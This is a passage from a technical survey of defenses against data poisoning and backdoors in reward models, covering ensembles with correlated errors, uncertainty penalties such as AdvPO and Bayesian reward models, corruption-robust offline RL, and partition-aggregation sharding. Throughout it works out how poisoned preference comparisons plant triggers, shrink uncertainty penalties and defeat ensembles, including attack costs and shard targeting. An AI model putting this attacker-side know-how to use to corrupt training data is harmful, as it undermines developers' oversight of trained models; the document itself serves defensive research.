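where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. With K = 5 and ρ = 0.65, K_eff is 5/3.6, or about 1.4. Five such reward models reduce the variance of the error only as much as 1.4 independent ones would. However many members the developer adds, K_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here.

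Afrin and Shihab also derive a limit on how much best-of-n sampling can exploit the remaining error. On average, the selected response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log n), where v measures the spread of the error in the combined score and equals the error's variance if the errors are normally distributed. If each member's error has a standard deviation of one point and n = 16, the limit is 2.35 points for one reward model and 2.00 for five with ρ = 0.65. At the same ρ, infinitely many members would lower the limit only to 1.90.

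These formulas describe ordinary errors much better than backdoors. If a trigger appears in one response out of 10,000 and adds 10 points to every member's score, it increases the variance of the error by only about 0.01. A developer who estimated ρ from ordinary responses would miss the trigger. Five members that have all learned the trigger protect against it no better than one does, however large K_eff is for ordinary errors.

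### Correlated errors in real panels

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four evaluators had an effective number of about 1.5. For a larger audit, they tested all 31 possible panels of one to five judges from a pool of five. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems, and each panel picked one answer per problem.

On the 120 problems reserved for the final test, averaging all five judges selected a correct answer 12 times. Taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement and weighting the judges based on their correlations each selected one 13 times. The single judge that had looked best beforehand selected one 9 times. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by about 2.8 percentage points on average.

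The audit covered only one task and one answer-writing model, which was right 3% of the time. Only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to pick. The result gives a developer little reason to prefer one rule for ordinary accuracy, and because nobody had poisoned the judges, it doesn't show how the rules would compare under attack.

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed,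 they were right 91% of the time.

The panel was right on 72% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Across all the datasets, Kohli's alternative voting rules closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. Most of the tests used classification. On a benchmark of preference pairs, which is closer to a reward model's task, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes. Reward models that share both a base model and preference data probably make even more correlated errors.

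### When only some members learn the corruption

Ensemble members trained on the same poisoned data may not all learn the corruption. If there is barely enough poison for the attack to work, some random seeds might produce corrupted members and others clean ones. Then m would be less than K, and the clean members would again somewhat dilute the corruption.

Suppose each of the five reward models in an ensemble learns the corruption with probability p, independently of the others. A large inflation carries through to the minimum score only if all five models learn it. If the reward is the mean minus one standard deviation, inflation raises the reward only when at least three models learn it. Suppression lowers the minimum score if even one model learns it. The table gives the probability of each case.

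| Chance that each member learns it (p) | All five learn it | At least three do | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 6% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Taking the minimum gives real protection against inflation when p is 50%, but it fails more than half the time when p is 90%. An attacker can probably raise p that far by adding more poison. Against suppression, using the minimum of five members gives the attack five chances to succeed. With the mean, the expected shift is pΔ in either direction. These calculations somewhat overstate how well the minimum protects against inflation, because members that share data and a base model are unlikely to learn the corruption independently.

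No published study appears to have measured how often reward models that differ only in their random seed learn a planted preference. The closest evidence is from other settings. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors in small trainable add-ons to a language model. Attack success was below 2% with up to 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25 or more. If that threshold is as sharp as it looks, few attacks would fall in the range where the outcome depends on the seed. But those figures come from one run per setting, and the paper notes that a gradual change with large differences between seeds could look the same. The seed in that study also determines which examples are poisoned, so repeated runs can't isolate the effect of training randomness on fixed data.

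In Rando and Tramèr's reward models, accuracy with the trigger fell gradually, from 42.5% to 28.2%, as the poisoned share of the data rose from 0.5% to 5%. Ensemble members may therefore learn a corruption to different degrees, rather than fully or not at all. That would leave less disagreement for an uncertainty penalty to act on than if some members were corrupted and others were not.

In Wu and colleagues' robot experiments, an attack computed from an already trained network had almost no success, probably because the victim's network started from different random values. The attacks that allowed for unknown starting values did best, so an attacker can plan for these differences, at least with small networks.

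Using different base models seems to add more variation. *PoisonBench* tested attacks meant to make models mention a target. With the same poisoned data, their average success ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B. If reward models vary as much, the poison might corrupt only some members of an ensemble built on several base models.

Developers shouldn't count on a base model's resistance, because a model that resists one attack may not resist the next. Changing only the trigger raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 6% to over 90%. A different attack, which made answers less helpful after a trigger, worked on all 21 models, lowering their scores by between 21 and 58 on the benchmark's scale. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack that works regardless of which model trains on the data. It survived 11 defenses that act on the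 data, including having another model paraphrase every example. All of these results concern language models that write text, and reward models may behave differently.

### Corruption inherited from a shared base model

Ensemble members can also share a corruption when their preference data is clean, if the developer built them all on a poisoned pretrained model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a backdoor needs about the same number of poisoned pretraining samples whatever the size of the dataset (250 in one setting). This seems to conflict with the theory that the amount of preference poisoning needed grows with the dataset. A likely explanation is that the theory concerns changes to the whole policy, while a backdoor's trigger is absent from nearly all clean examples, so the poisoned samples have little clean data to outweigh.

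A backdoor in the base model would affect an ensemble only if it survived reward-model training and changed the scores. Reward models' inherited preferences for words about love or freedom show that some base-model traits survive. But each member trains its own output layer, so a planted feature could raise the score in one member and lower it in another. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a deliberate backdoor.

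If the reward models in an ensemble share a corrupted base model, training each on separate preference data would not remove the corruption. Using different base models would remove it, unless the same poisoned text had entered the pretraining data of all of them.

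## Uncertainty estimates that poisoned data can lower

A penalty for disagreement doesn't help against a corruption that every ensemble member has learned. Some methods instead estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, by checking how closely a response resembles the training data. They penalize unfamiliar responses, which makes sense if the errors are accidental. But poisoned examples are part of the training data, so they make the attacker's responses look familiar and lower the penalty on them.

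### From familiar features to a penalty

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, a method meant to give the benefits of an ensemble without holding several large models in memory. AdvPO estimates uncertainty using only the reward model's last layer. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the embedding e. The last layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the score is r = θᵀe, where θ is the list of weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that embeddings generalize well because they draw on pretraining, while θ depends entirely on the preference data. They therefore measure how well the data determine θ.

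The first step is to summarize the training data in a feature covariance matrix:

M = γI + Σ e eᵀ.

The sum covers every chosen and rejected response in the preference data. The positive regularization constant γ keeps M invertible, and I is the identity matrix. M is large in directions that many training embeddings share and small in directions that few share.

The second step gives each new response a confidence interval, whose width is

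U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

U is small for familiar embeddings and large for unfamiliar ones, while b sets the overall level of caution. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the true reward differs from the predicted reward by at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.

The third step subtracts the width from the score, giving R = r − U. The developer inverts M only once, so the penalty adds little computation to each response.

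AdvPO uses a milder penalty than subtracting U from every response. It finds the single plausible θ that gives the policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses. Subtracting U gives each response its own worst-case reward, even if no single plausible θ would make all the rewards that low. AdvPO's penalty is b √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references.

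To test the width, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a larger gold model, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. As PPO exploited the reward model, U rose along with the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which have about as many parameters in total, tracked the gap less well in summarization, and using five didn't fix this.

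When policies were trained on human preferences, AdvPO's summaries won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's and lost 18%. Against a version of PPO that also used reference responses, AdvPO won only 55% and lost 39%, so some of its advantage came from those responses. Subtracting U from each response's reward separately also beat ordinary PPO on summaries, winning 50% of comparisons and losing 30%.

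### Bayesian reward models

Bayesian reward models produce a similar penalty by keeping a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best value. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) first trained a reward model in the usual way, then used the Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution as a normal one centered on the trained weights. The distribution is narrower in directions where the training loss rises more steeply as the weights move, and many informative examples make it rise steeply.

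Each response then has a mean score and a variance. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues subtracted a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from the mean, with similar results. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, an ordinary reward model eventually picked worse responses as n grew, and the penalties reduced this problem considerably. In an extreme example of the errors they wanted to prevent, a policy had collapsed into repeating phrases about integrity and quality. The reward model scored that response 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. Such text resembles little in the training data, so a penalty on unfamiliar responses is well suited to it.

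Their version covers small trainable matrices throughout the network. A version that needs less computation treats only the last layer as uncertain. Hahami and colleagues point out that this can make the distribution over rewards exactly normal, in which case their variance penalty is exact. They add that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the model's real uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a last layer of about 512 weights and uses the result to choose which comparisons to ask people about.

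### Poisoned examples count as evidence

Suppose a feature equals 1 in responses with the attacker's trigger and 0 in all others. If γ = 1, b = 1 and we ignore every other feature, M and the width are both 1 when there are no examples of the trigger. Each example adds 1 to M, so after k examples the width is 1/√(1 + k). Three poisoned examples cut it to 0.5, and 99 cut it to 0.1. These figures, like the other worked examples in this section, come from the formulas, not from experiments.

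Suppose the reward model gives the corrupted response 1.5 and gives 2.0 to an honest response whose main feature never appeared in the training data. After the penalty, the corrupted response has 1.4 and the honest one 1.0, so the corrupted response now ranks higher. The penalty has shifted the difference between their scores by 0.9 points in the attacker's favor. With β = 0.1, that shift multiplies the odds of the corrupted response relative to the honest one by exp(9), or about 8,100.

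The poisoned examples would normally also raise the corrupted response's score, so the attacker benefits from both a higher score and a smaller penalty.

M contains no labels, so if an attacker only flips the labels of existing comparisons and the embeddings stay the same, the interval's center moves but its width doesn't change. The interval is no longer guaranteed to contain the true reward, because the labels no longer follow the true preferences.

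An attacker can narrow the width even without false labels. If both responses in a pair mention the same product, the product's feature cancels when the reward model subtracts one score from the other. The label then carries no information about that feature's weight, but each pair still adds 2 to M in the feature's direction, so fifty pairs reduce the width to about 0.1.

Evidence builds up more slowly under the Laplace approximation. A comparison counts for p(1 − p) instead of 1, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, so comparisons that the model already predicts confidently add little. Suppose that in each of 99 poisoned comparisons, only the chosen response has the trigger, and that the trigger's weight has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1. The fitted weight is then about 3.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Subtracting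 one standard deviation leaves the trigger with a weight of nearly 2.9, while an unfamiliar feature with a fitted weight of 0 falls to −1.

Contradictory labels don't increase this uncertainty. If 50 of the 99 comparisons favored the trigger and 49 opposed it, the fitted weight would be close to zero and its standard deviation would be only about 0.2. The estimate measures how precisely the data determine the weight, not whether the labelers agree.

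Combining the method with an ensemble can make the problem worse. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues treat the members' errors as independent, so the variance of the mean score is the members' average variance divided by the number of members. With five members that all learned the 99 poisoned comparisons, the standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.22, but the mean score keeps the planted 3.35 points.

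The uncertainty estimates would look accurate to a developer who checked them on held-out comparisons from the same poisoned pool, because the held-out labels contain the same false preference. Using the estimates to decide what to ask annotators is also risky, because the system would ask fewer questions about the trigger, and honest answers to those questions might have corrected the error.

An attacker can also exploit AdvPO's reference responses. Zhang and colleagues used the chosen response from the dataset as the reference for each prompt, and in a poisoned comparison that is the response the attacker wants. AdvPO's penalty is zero when the policy's average embedding matches that of the references, so AdvPO may penalize a policy for leaving out the attacker's feature. Zhang and colleagues also suggest taking references from the starting model, which would avoid this problem if that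 model is clean.

### Corruption with no data behind it

The penalty can still work when an attacker tampers with a finished reward model instead of its training data. Suppose the attacker edits the last layer so that a rare feature adds Δ = 10 to the score. If the developer computes M from trusted comparisons that never contain the feature, the width in the feature's direction stays at 1 and the full penalty applies.

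With b = 1, however, the penalty removes only one of the ten points, because U depends on the embedding and not on Δ. The developer would need b = 10 to cancel the attack, which would also take ten points from every honest response with an unfamiliar feature of the same size. Ensemble variance, by contrast, grows with Δ² when only some members are corrupted.

AdvPO protects less than a separate penalty on each response if the trigger is rare. Suppose the trigger appears in 1% of prompts, the policy gives the attacker's response to all of them, and the references never contain the feature. The feature then makes up only 1% of the average embedding. If the policy's other differences from the references have a combined width of 1, AdvPO subtracts about 0.01 points from each triggered response, while the per-response penalty subtracts 1 point.

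An attacker who can change the whole network could avoid the penalty by giving triggered responses the same embedding as excellent ordinary ones. The width would then be small because the developer's own data contain many similar embeddings. The attacker could also supply a false M with the model, so the developer has to compute M independently. A developer with enough trusted comparisons could also retrain the last layer on them. With regularization, a feature that never appears in those comparisons gets a weight of zero, which removes an edit confined to that layer.

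### Fitting a reward when some data are false

The width shrinks too far because the calculation treats every example as correct. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some examples are false. An attacker reads all N comparisons and changes up to a fraction ε of them, altering the responses, the labels or both. The learning algorithm is given ε but no record of which comparisons the attacker changed. The reward is again a weighted sum of d features, added up over H steps.

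Their method first fits the reward by trimmed likelihood. It chooses the weights together with the (1 − ε)N comparisons that those weights fit best, and ignores the rest. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so the algorithm alternates between dropping the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst and refitting the weights to the others, until the fit barely improves. Because an attacker may also have altered the features, the algorithm filters out unusual feature values before fitting.

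Trimming works best when honest comparisons contradict the poisoned ones. A backdoor is harder to remove because no honest comparison contains the trigger. The reward model can fit the poisoned comparisons very well by putting a large weight on the trigger, so trimming may keep them and drop honest comparisons that are hard to predict.

The next step is to build a confidence set around the fitted weights. The set contains every θ whose average log-likelihood falls short of the fitted one's by no more than about

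6εH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first doesn't. An ordinary confidence set would keep shrinking as poisoned and honest examples accumulated in the same proportions.

The term with ε is large enough to neutralize a simple backdoor. Suppose the responses in each poisoned comparison differ only in the trigger. Changing the trigger's weight from a large positive number to zero lowers the log-likelihood of each poisoned comparison by at most log 2, or about 0.69. These comparisons make up at most a fraction ε of the data, so the average log-likelihood falls by at most about 0.69ε, well within the allowance of 6εH√d. The confidence set therefore includes rewards that give the trigger zero weight, even if the fitted reward gives it a large positive weight.

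Finally, the algorithm looks for a policy that does well, relative to a reference policy, under the least favorable reward in the set. Under some of those rewards, a policy that relies on the trigger gains nothing from it, so the poisoned comparisons alone can't make the algorithm favor that policy.

### What the guarantee covers

Mandal and colleagues bound how much lower the resulting policy's true reward can be than that of a good target policy. The bound depends on ε and on coverage, meaning how well the clean data represent the features that matter. The table shows the dependence on ε with everything else fixed, assuming there is enough data that corruption is the main source of error.

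| What the clean data must cover | Dependence on ε | Reduction in the bound when ε falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | about 41-fold |
| Every direction in which the target policy varies | ε^(1/4) | about 3-fold |
| The target policy's average features | √ε | 10-fold |

The second and third conditions are both weaker than the first, and neither implies the other. The rate in the second row is worse because the algorithm uses a reinforcement-learning routine that returns only how good a policy is. In the third row, the routine also returns how that value changes as the reward changes, which gives a better rate with far fewer calls.

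The strongest guarantee can't apply to a typical backdoor because it requires clean comparisons that vary in every direction, including the trigger's, and clean data doesn't contain the trigger. The other two can apply because they need the data to cover only the target policy's behavior.

Even then, they limit only the average loss. If the policy's response is ten points worse on one prompt in 10,000, it loses 0.001 points on average. A bound that rules this out would need an extremely small ε.

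For models with large embeddings, the bounds are too loose to be useful. With one step and d = 4,096, the theory's limits on the features and weights already prevent any policy from losing more than 128 points. The third bound contains a factor of √ε · d^(3/2). If we set all its other factors to 1, it falls below 128 only when the attacker has changed fewer than about one comparison in four million. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in preliminary grid-world simulations and leave fine-tuning language models to later work.

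### Pessimism about values

Multi-step reinforcement learning also has to estimate values, the total reward likely to follow an action. Offline methods such as *GEM* combine several value estimators cautiously, but corrupted records can skew all of them at once.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 accurate records of an action's value, each showing 1, and 10 corrupted records showing 50. Their average is about 5.5. If each member of an ensemble averages its own random resample of the records, the members' estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average leaves 4.1, still about four times the true value. If the members differed only in their random seed, their estimates would probably vary even less.

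Discarding the highest tenth of the records would recover the true value exactly. Mandal and colleagues follow the same principle by requiring a reinforcement-learning routine that is robust to corruption, as well as choosing the reward cautiously. In their two settings with weaker coverage, the method therefore combines robust estimation with pessimism.

### Limiting how much poison can narrow the width

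In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to several agents with different preferences. They measure success by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own behavior. The gap grows almost in proportion to ε if the clean data cover every feature direction, and with √ε if they cover only one equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it. The algorithms for these two cases take too long to run in practice. A third algorithm finds a looser kind of equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate their choices, and achieves the √ε rate in much less time.

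With the weaker coverage, Nika and colleagues use a width much like AdvPO's to make their value estimates cautious. But they average the feature matrix over the dataset and add ε to it in every direction. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so a fraction ε of poisoned examples can add at most ε in any direction. Since the matrix already has at least ε in every direction, the poison can at most double it in any of them, which narrows the width by at most a factor of √2.

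The same idea could be applied to the earlier case with 99 poisoned examples. A developer who expects up to 100 should set γ to 100 instead of 1. Raising b from 1 to 10 keeps the width of an unfamiliar response at 1. The 99 poisoned examples then reduce that width to √(100/199), or about 0.71, instead of 0.1.

This limits the false confidence but doesn't correct the score. If the poison has raised the reward by three points, subtracting 0.71 still leaves most of the gain. The developer would also need a larger b or a trimmed fit. The penalty also grows for rare honest features. A feature with 99 honest examples gets the same width of 0.71 and would need 9,900 examples to bring it down to 0.1.

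## Training members on separate data

If a developer splits the preference data into K non-overlapping shards and trains one reward model on each, k poisoned comparisons can corrupt at most k of the models. An attack that would have reached every model through shared data may then corrupt only a minority, and the combining rules can weaken its effect. But hundreds of poisoned comparisons will usually reach every shard. Whether sharding still helps then depends on how much poisoned data a reward model needs before it learns the corruption.

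### A guarantee from counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a proof for classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. The method assigns each training example to a shard using a hash, a number that depends only on the example's content. It trains one classifier per shard and returns the label with the most votes. Adding or removing an example changes one shard, so it changes at most one vote.

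In the worst case, a changed vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. A leader ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes therefore still wins after k changes. If 20 members vote 15 to 5, the gap of 10 is enough for k = 4, which requires 9. A fifth change could tie the vote at 10 to 10, so the guarantee extends to five changes only if the tie-breaking rule favors the original winner. Without relying on that rule, 20 members can certify at most k = 9, and only with a unanimous vote.

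The guarantee doesn't require the developer's data to be clean. If an attacker has made four changes and the vote is 15 to 5, the original data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the attacker has to poison training data to make the trigger work. For a backdoor, the developer counts the votes on the input that contains the trigger.

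The method of assigning preference pairs to shards affects how many flipped labels the ensemble can withstand. Levine and Feizi's basic method hashes the label together with the input, so flipping a label can move an example to another shard. A flip then counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and k = 4 protects against only two flips. Their second version, for attackers who can change only labels, assigns shards without using the label, so each flip counts as one change. For preference pairs, the developer would hash the prompt and both responses in an order that doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose.

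Each member's training must also avoid using anything computed from the pooled data. Levine and Feizi noticed that existing training code computed normalization constants from the whole training set, so they recalculated the constants for each shard. If a developer standardizes reward scores with statistics from the pooled comparisons, or uses the pool to decide when to stop training, one poisoned comparison can influence all K members.

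### Votes on actions and on words

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to offline reinforcement learning. It assigns each recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards to one shard, trains a policy on each shard, and has the policies vote on every action. The attacker may replace anything in a sequence, including its rewards. As with classifiers, the chosen action is certified if it wins by enough votes.

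One wrong action at a critical moment can cause most of the damage. In the video game Pong, a bad move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the point. *COPA* therefore includes a rule that adds up the votes from the last few states, which suits tasks where the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next. Suppose 20 policies vote 11 to 9 at a critical moment, after voting 17 to 3 for the same action in each of the two previous states. The 11–9 vote certifies nothing by itself, but the total over the three states is 45 to 15. One corrupted policy can narrow that lead by at most six votes, two in each state, so the action still wins if four policies are corrupted. *COPA* also certifies a lower bound on the total reward, based on all the actions that a given amount of poison could cause.

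In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards and trained a language model on each with DPO. The 20 models write an answer together by repeatedly voting on the next token (a word or part of one) and adding the winner to the text.

Guaranteeing a whole answer this way is hard, because changing one token changes the context for every later vote. With OLMo-1B, a small open language model, Ghitu and Wicker certified the first token against one change for 95% of prompts and against nine changes for 46%. The certified text averaged about six tokens for one change and half a token for nine.

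Most changes to an answer are harmless, so they also developed Targeted Partition Aggregation, which calculates how many changes to the training data an attacker would need to produce a particular unwanted token or phrase. Suppose 12 models vote for "Sorry", seven for "I" and one for "Sure". The five-vote lead guarantees "Sorry" against only two changes. An attacker who wants "Sure" needs at least six, because after five changes "Sure" has at most six votes and "Sorry" still has at least seven. With OLMo-1B, the targeted certificates covered the first token for every prompt at k = 3 and for 55% of prompts at k = 9.

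Ghitu and Wicker then attacked the ensemble with the method from *PoisonBench*, poisoning about 10% of the whole dataset so that a trigger question would make the models mention a chosen target. The drop from 35.7% to 1.49% mentioned earlier came from OLMo-1B with Trump as the target. The ensemble did better than a single model in all 24 comparisons, which covered three language models, four targets and two levels of sampling randomness. The ensemble's highest rate was 5.73%.

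The certificates can't explain this result because they cover at most nine changes, while 10% of the dataset is thousands of comparisons. Random sharding also leaves about 10% of every shard poisoned. The result may partly be because each member trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. This kept the total computation equal, but Ghitu and Wicker didn't test a single model trained for 250 steps, which might also have learned the backdoor poorly.

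The vote could account for another part, because it can hide a corruption that every member has partly learned. Suppose all 20 members are as corrupted as the single model, and each independently favors mentioning the target 35.7% of the time. If a single vote decides whether to mention it, at least 11 members would favor doing so only about 6% of the time. This figure is rough because real answers involve many votes and members' choices are correlated.

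### From votes to reward scores

The members in that experiment are policies that vote on every token a user reads, whereas reward models score whole responses. Separating the data protects reward models in the same way, since k changed comparisons still reach at most k of them. Voting's protection applies only if the developer combines the scores in a similar way. If the developer averages the scores of 20 members, a shift of Δ in one member's score still moves the reward by Δ/20, and Δ has no limit. If all 20 have partly learned a corruption, the reward moves by the average of their shifts, which a vote might have hidden.

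Reward models could vote by comparing each response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt. The reward would be the share of the K members that score the response above the reference, so each changed comparison moves it by at most 1/K. If poisoning changes at most k comparisons for each response, the difference in reward between two responses changes by at most 2k/K, and the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy changes by at most a factor of exp(2k/(Kβ)). With K = 20 and β = 0.1, that factor is 2.7 for k = 1 and 55 for k = 4. This limit on the damage is weaker than Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee of an unchanged output, and voting discards the information in the size of each member's scores.

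### Whether poison works by number or by share

Random sharding keeps the poisoned share of each member's data about the same but reduces the number of poisoned examples each member sees. If 1% of 40,000 comparisons are poisoned, the full dataset has 400 poisoned comparisons, while each of 20 shards has about 20 among its 2,000. If a reward model learns the corruption based on the poisoned share, and 1% is enough, every member learns it and m stays equal to K. If learning depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, 20 may be too few, and m could fall to zero.

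An experiment at one dataset size can't show whether the number of poisoned comparisons matters or their share of the data. Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned to favor harmful responses when about 200 comparisons, or about 0.5% of the data, were poisoned. For a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, the table shows how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs if the 0.5% share matters, and how many if the count of 200 does. The attacker is assumed to choose which shards the poisoned comparisons go into.

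| Models the attacker has to corrupt | If 0.5% of a model's data is enough | If 200 examples are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 200 | 200 |
| 1 of 20 members | 10 | 200 |
| 11 of 20 members | 110 | 2,200 |
| All 20 members | 200 | 4,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, sharding means the attacker needs 11 times as many to win a majority vote. If it depends on their share of the training data, sharding lowers the number needed for a majority, and ten poisoned comparisons are enough to corrupt one member. When the ensemble uses its members' minimum score, the attacker could then suppress any response by making that member score it low. An attacker can target particular shards only by computing the hash before submitting the examples, so the developer should include a secret random key in the hash to spread the poison roughly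 evenly.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to teach the behavior, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

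The same group also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, using datasets closer in size to a preference dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. But the added clean examples were ordinary instructions unrelated to the backdoor. The training data also included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and there were always as many of these as there were poisoned examples.

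That detail suggests when each explanation should hold. Suppose the attacker wants advertisements to score highly, and the data contain 100 honest comparisons that favor an ordinary answer over an advertisement and 200 poisoned ones that favor the advertisement. Without regularization, the Bradley-Terry model scores advertisements higher by log(200/100), or 0.69 points. If the data are split randomly into 20 shards, an average shard has five honest comparisons and ten poisoned ones, so its member learns the same 0.69-point gap. When honest data contradict the poison, random sharding doesn't help, because the gap depends on the ratio of poisoned to honest comparisons, which stays the same on average.

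Honest data don't counteract a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. In the earlier Laplace example, about 100 poisoned comparisons gave the trigger a weight of about 3.4. With the same prior, the five in an average shard give it a weight of about 1.2. Sharding removes almost two-thirds of the shift, but every member keeps the remaining 1.2 points, so none of the combining rules reduces them further. With β = 0.1, they still multiply the odds of the triggered response by more than 100,000. The failure with 100 documents suggests that a real network may have a sharper threshold than this formula, in which case sharding would work much better.

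Souly and colleagues didn't test reward models or preference data. They also found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same training batch, and suggested that the number of training steps containing poison matters too. If so, a developer who makes up for the missing data by training each member on its small shard many times could restore some of the poison's effect. Ghitu and Wicker's results fit the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, since the share of poison was about 10% everywhere and the attack still failed. The evidence would be stronger if they had measured how often one shard's model mentioned the target when answering alone.

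### Splitting by source

A developer who knows where each comparison came from doesn't have to rely on either explanation. Suppose 20 vendors each supply 2,000 comparisons, and one vendor poisons 400 of its own. If each vendor's data train a separate reward model, one member trains on 20% poisoned data and almost certainly learns the corruption, while the other 19 train on none. With Δ = 10, the mean shifts by half a point, and the minimum can't rise above the clean members' scores. Random sharding would spread the same 400 comparisons over all 20 members, and if a 1% share were enough for them to learn the corruption, the reward would rise by the full ten points.

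Putting all of a vendor's data in one shard also makes the voting guarantee much stronger, because falsifying all 2,000 of that vendor's comparisons can change only one vote. A vote of 15 to 5 then protects against four completely dishonest vendors, whereas with shards based on individual examples it protects against four changed comparisons.

This arrangement depends on accurate records of where the data came from. It fails if one attacker works through many vendors or controls the platform that collects everyone's labels. Vendors' data also differs for reasons other than poisoning. If only one vendor supplies medical comparisons, only one member learns much about medicine, and a vote or a disagreement penalty could override the member that is most accurate on medical questions. Giving every vendor the same mix of prompts would reduce this problem.

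### Members that see most of the data

Members would be more accurate if each trained on everything except one part. With 20 parts, the first member trains on all but part 1, the second on all but part 2, and so on. If all the poison is in one part, exactly one member is clean, and taking the minimum of the members' scores keeps an inflated response's score at or below the one the clean member gives it. If two parts contain poison, every member trains on at least one of them, so none is clean.

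*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a compromise for classifiers in which several members train on each part of the data. This gives better guarantees than Levine and Feizi's method. The table compares the arrangements for 20 members and 20 parts.

| Arrangement | Data each member sees | Members reached by one poisoned part | Members reached by two poisoned parts |
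|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Each part trains two members | 10% | 2 | up to 4 |
| Each member leaves out one part | 95% | 19 | 20 |
| All members share everything | 100% | 20 | 20 |

Leaving out one of 20 parts is nearly useless if the parts are random, because two poisoned comparisons land in the same part only 5% of the time. It makes more sense when each part is one vendor's data and the developer expects at most one vendor to be dishonest. Guaranteeing a clean member with two dishonest vendors would require leaving out every possible pair, which takes 190 members. Suppression is a worse problem because one dishonest vendor's data reaches 19 of the 20 members, and under the minimum, a low score from any of them is enough to give a response a low reward.

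If each ensemble member trains on a separate shard of the data, the minimum of their rewards is taken over at least one clean member as long as one shard is clean. With 20 random shards, fewer than 20 poisoned comparisons always leave at least one shard clean, but with 100 poisoned comparisons the chance of that is only about 11%.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues also split the training data in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, trains two to four policies on non-overlapping subsets with a cautious form of DPO. For each possible response, it takes the lowest probability that any policy gives, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. They designed it to prevent overoptimization and didn't test it on poisoned data.

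One clean member isn't enough to protect an ensemble of policies, because a policy that raises one response's probability has to lower the probabilities of others. Suppose three clean policies give the attacker's response a probability of 0.1% and a corrupted fourth gives it 99.99%. Taking the lowest probability for each response leaves the attacker's response with 0.1% and all the other responses with at most 0.01% combined. After rescaling, the attacker's response has a probability of at least about 91%. The exact version of PEPO draws responses from one policy and rejects those that have low probability under the others. In this example it would reject about 999 draws in 1,000, which would at least alert the developer. A faster version takes the minimum token by token and has no rejection step. Reward models with a fixed zero point avoid this problem because their scores don't have to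 sum to one.

### The cost of splitting data

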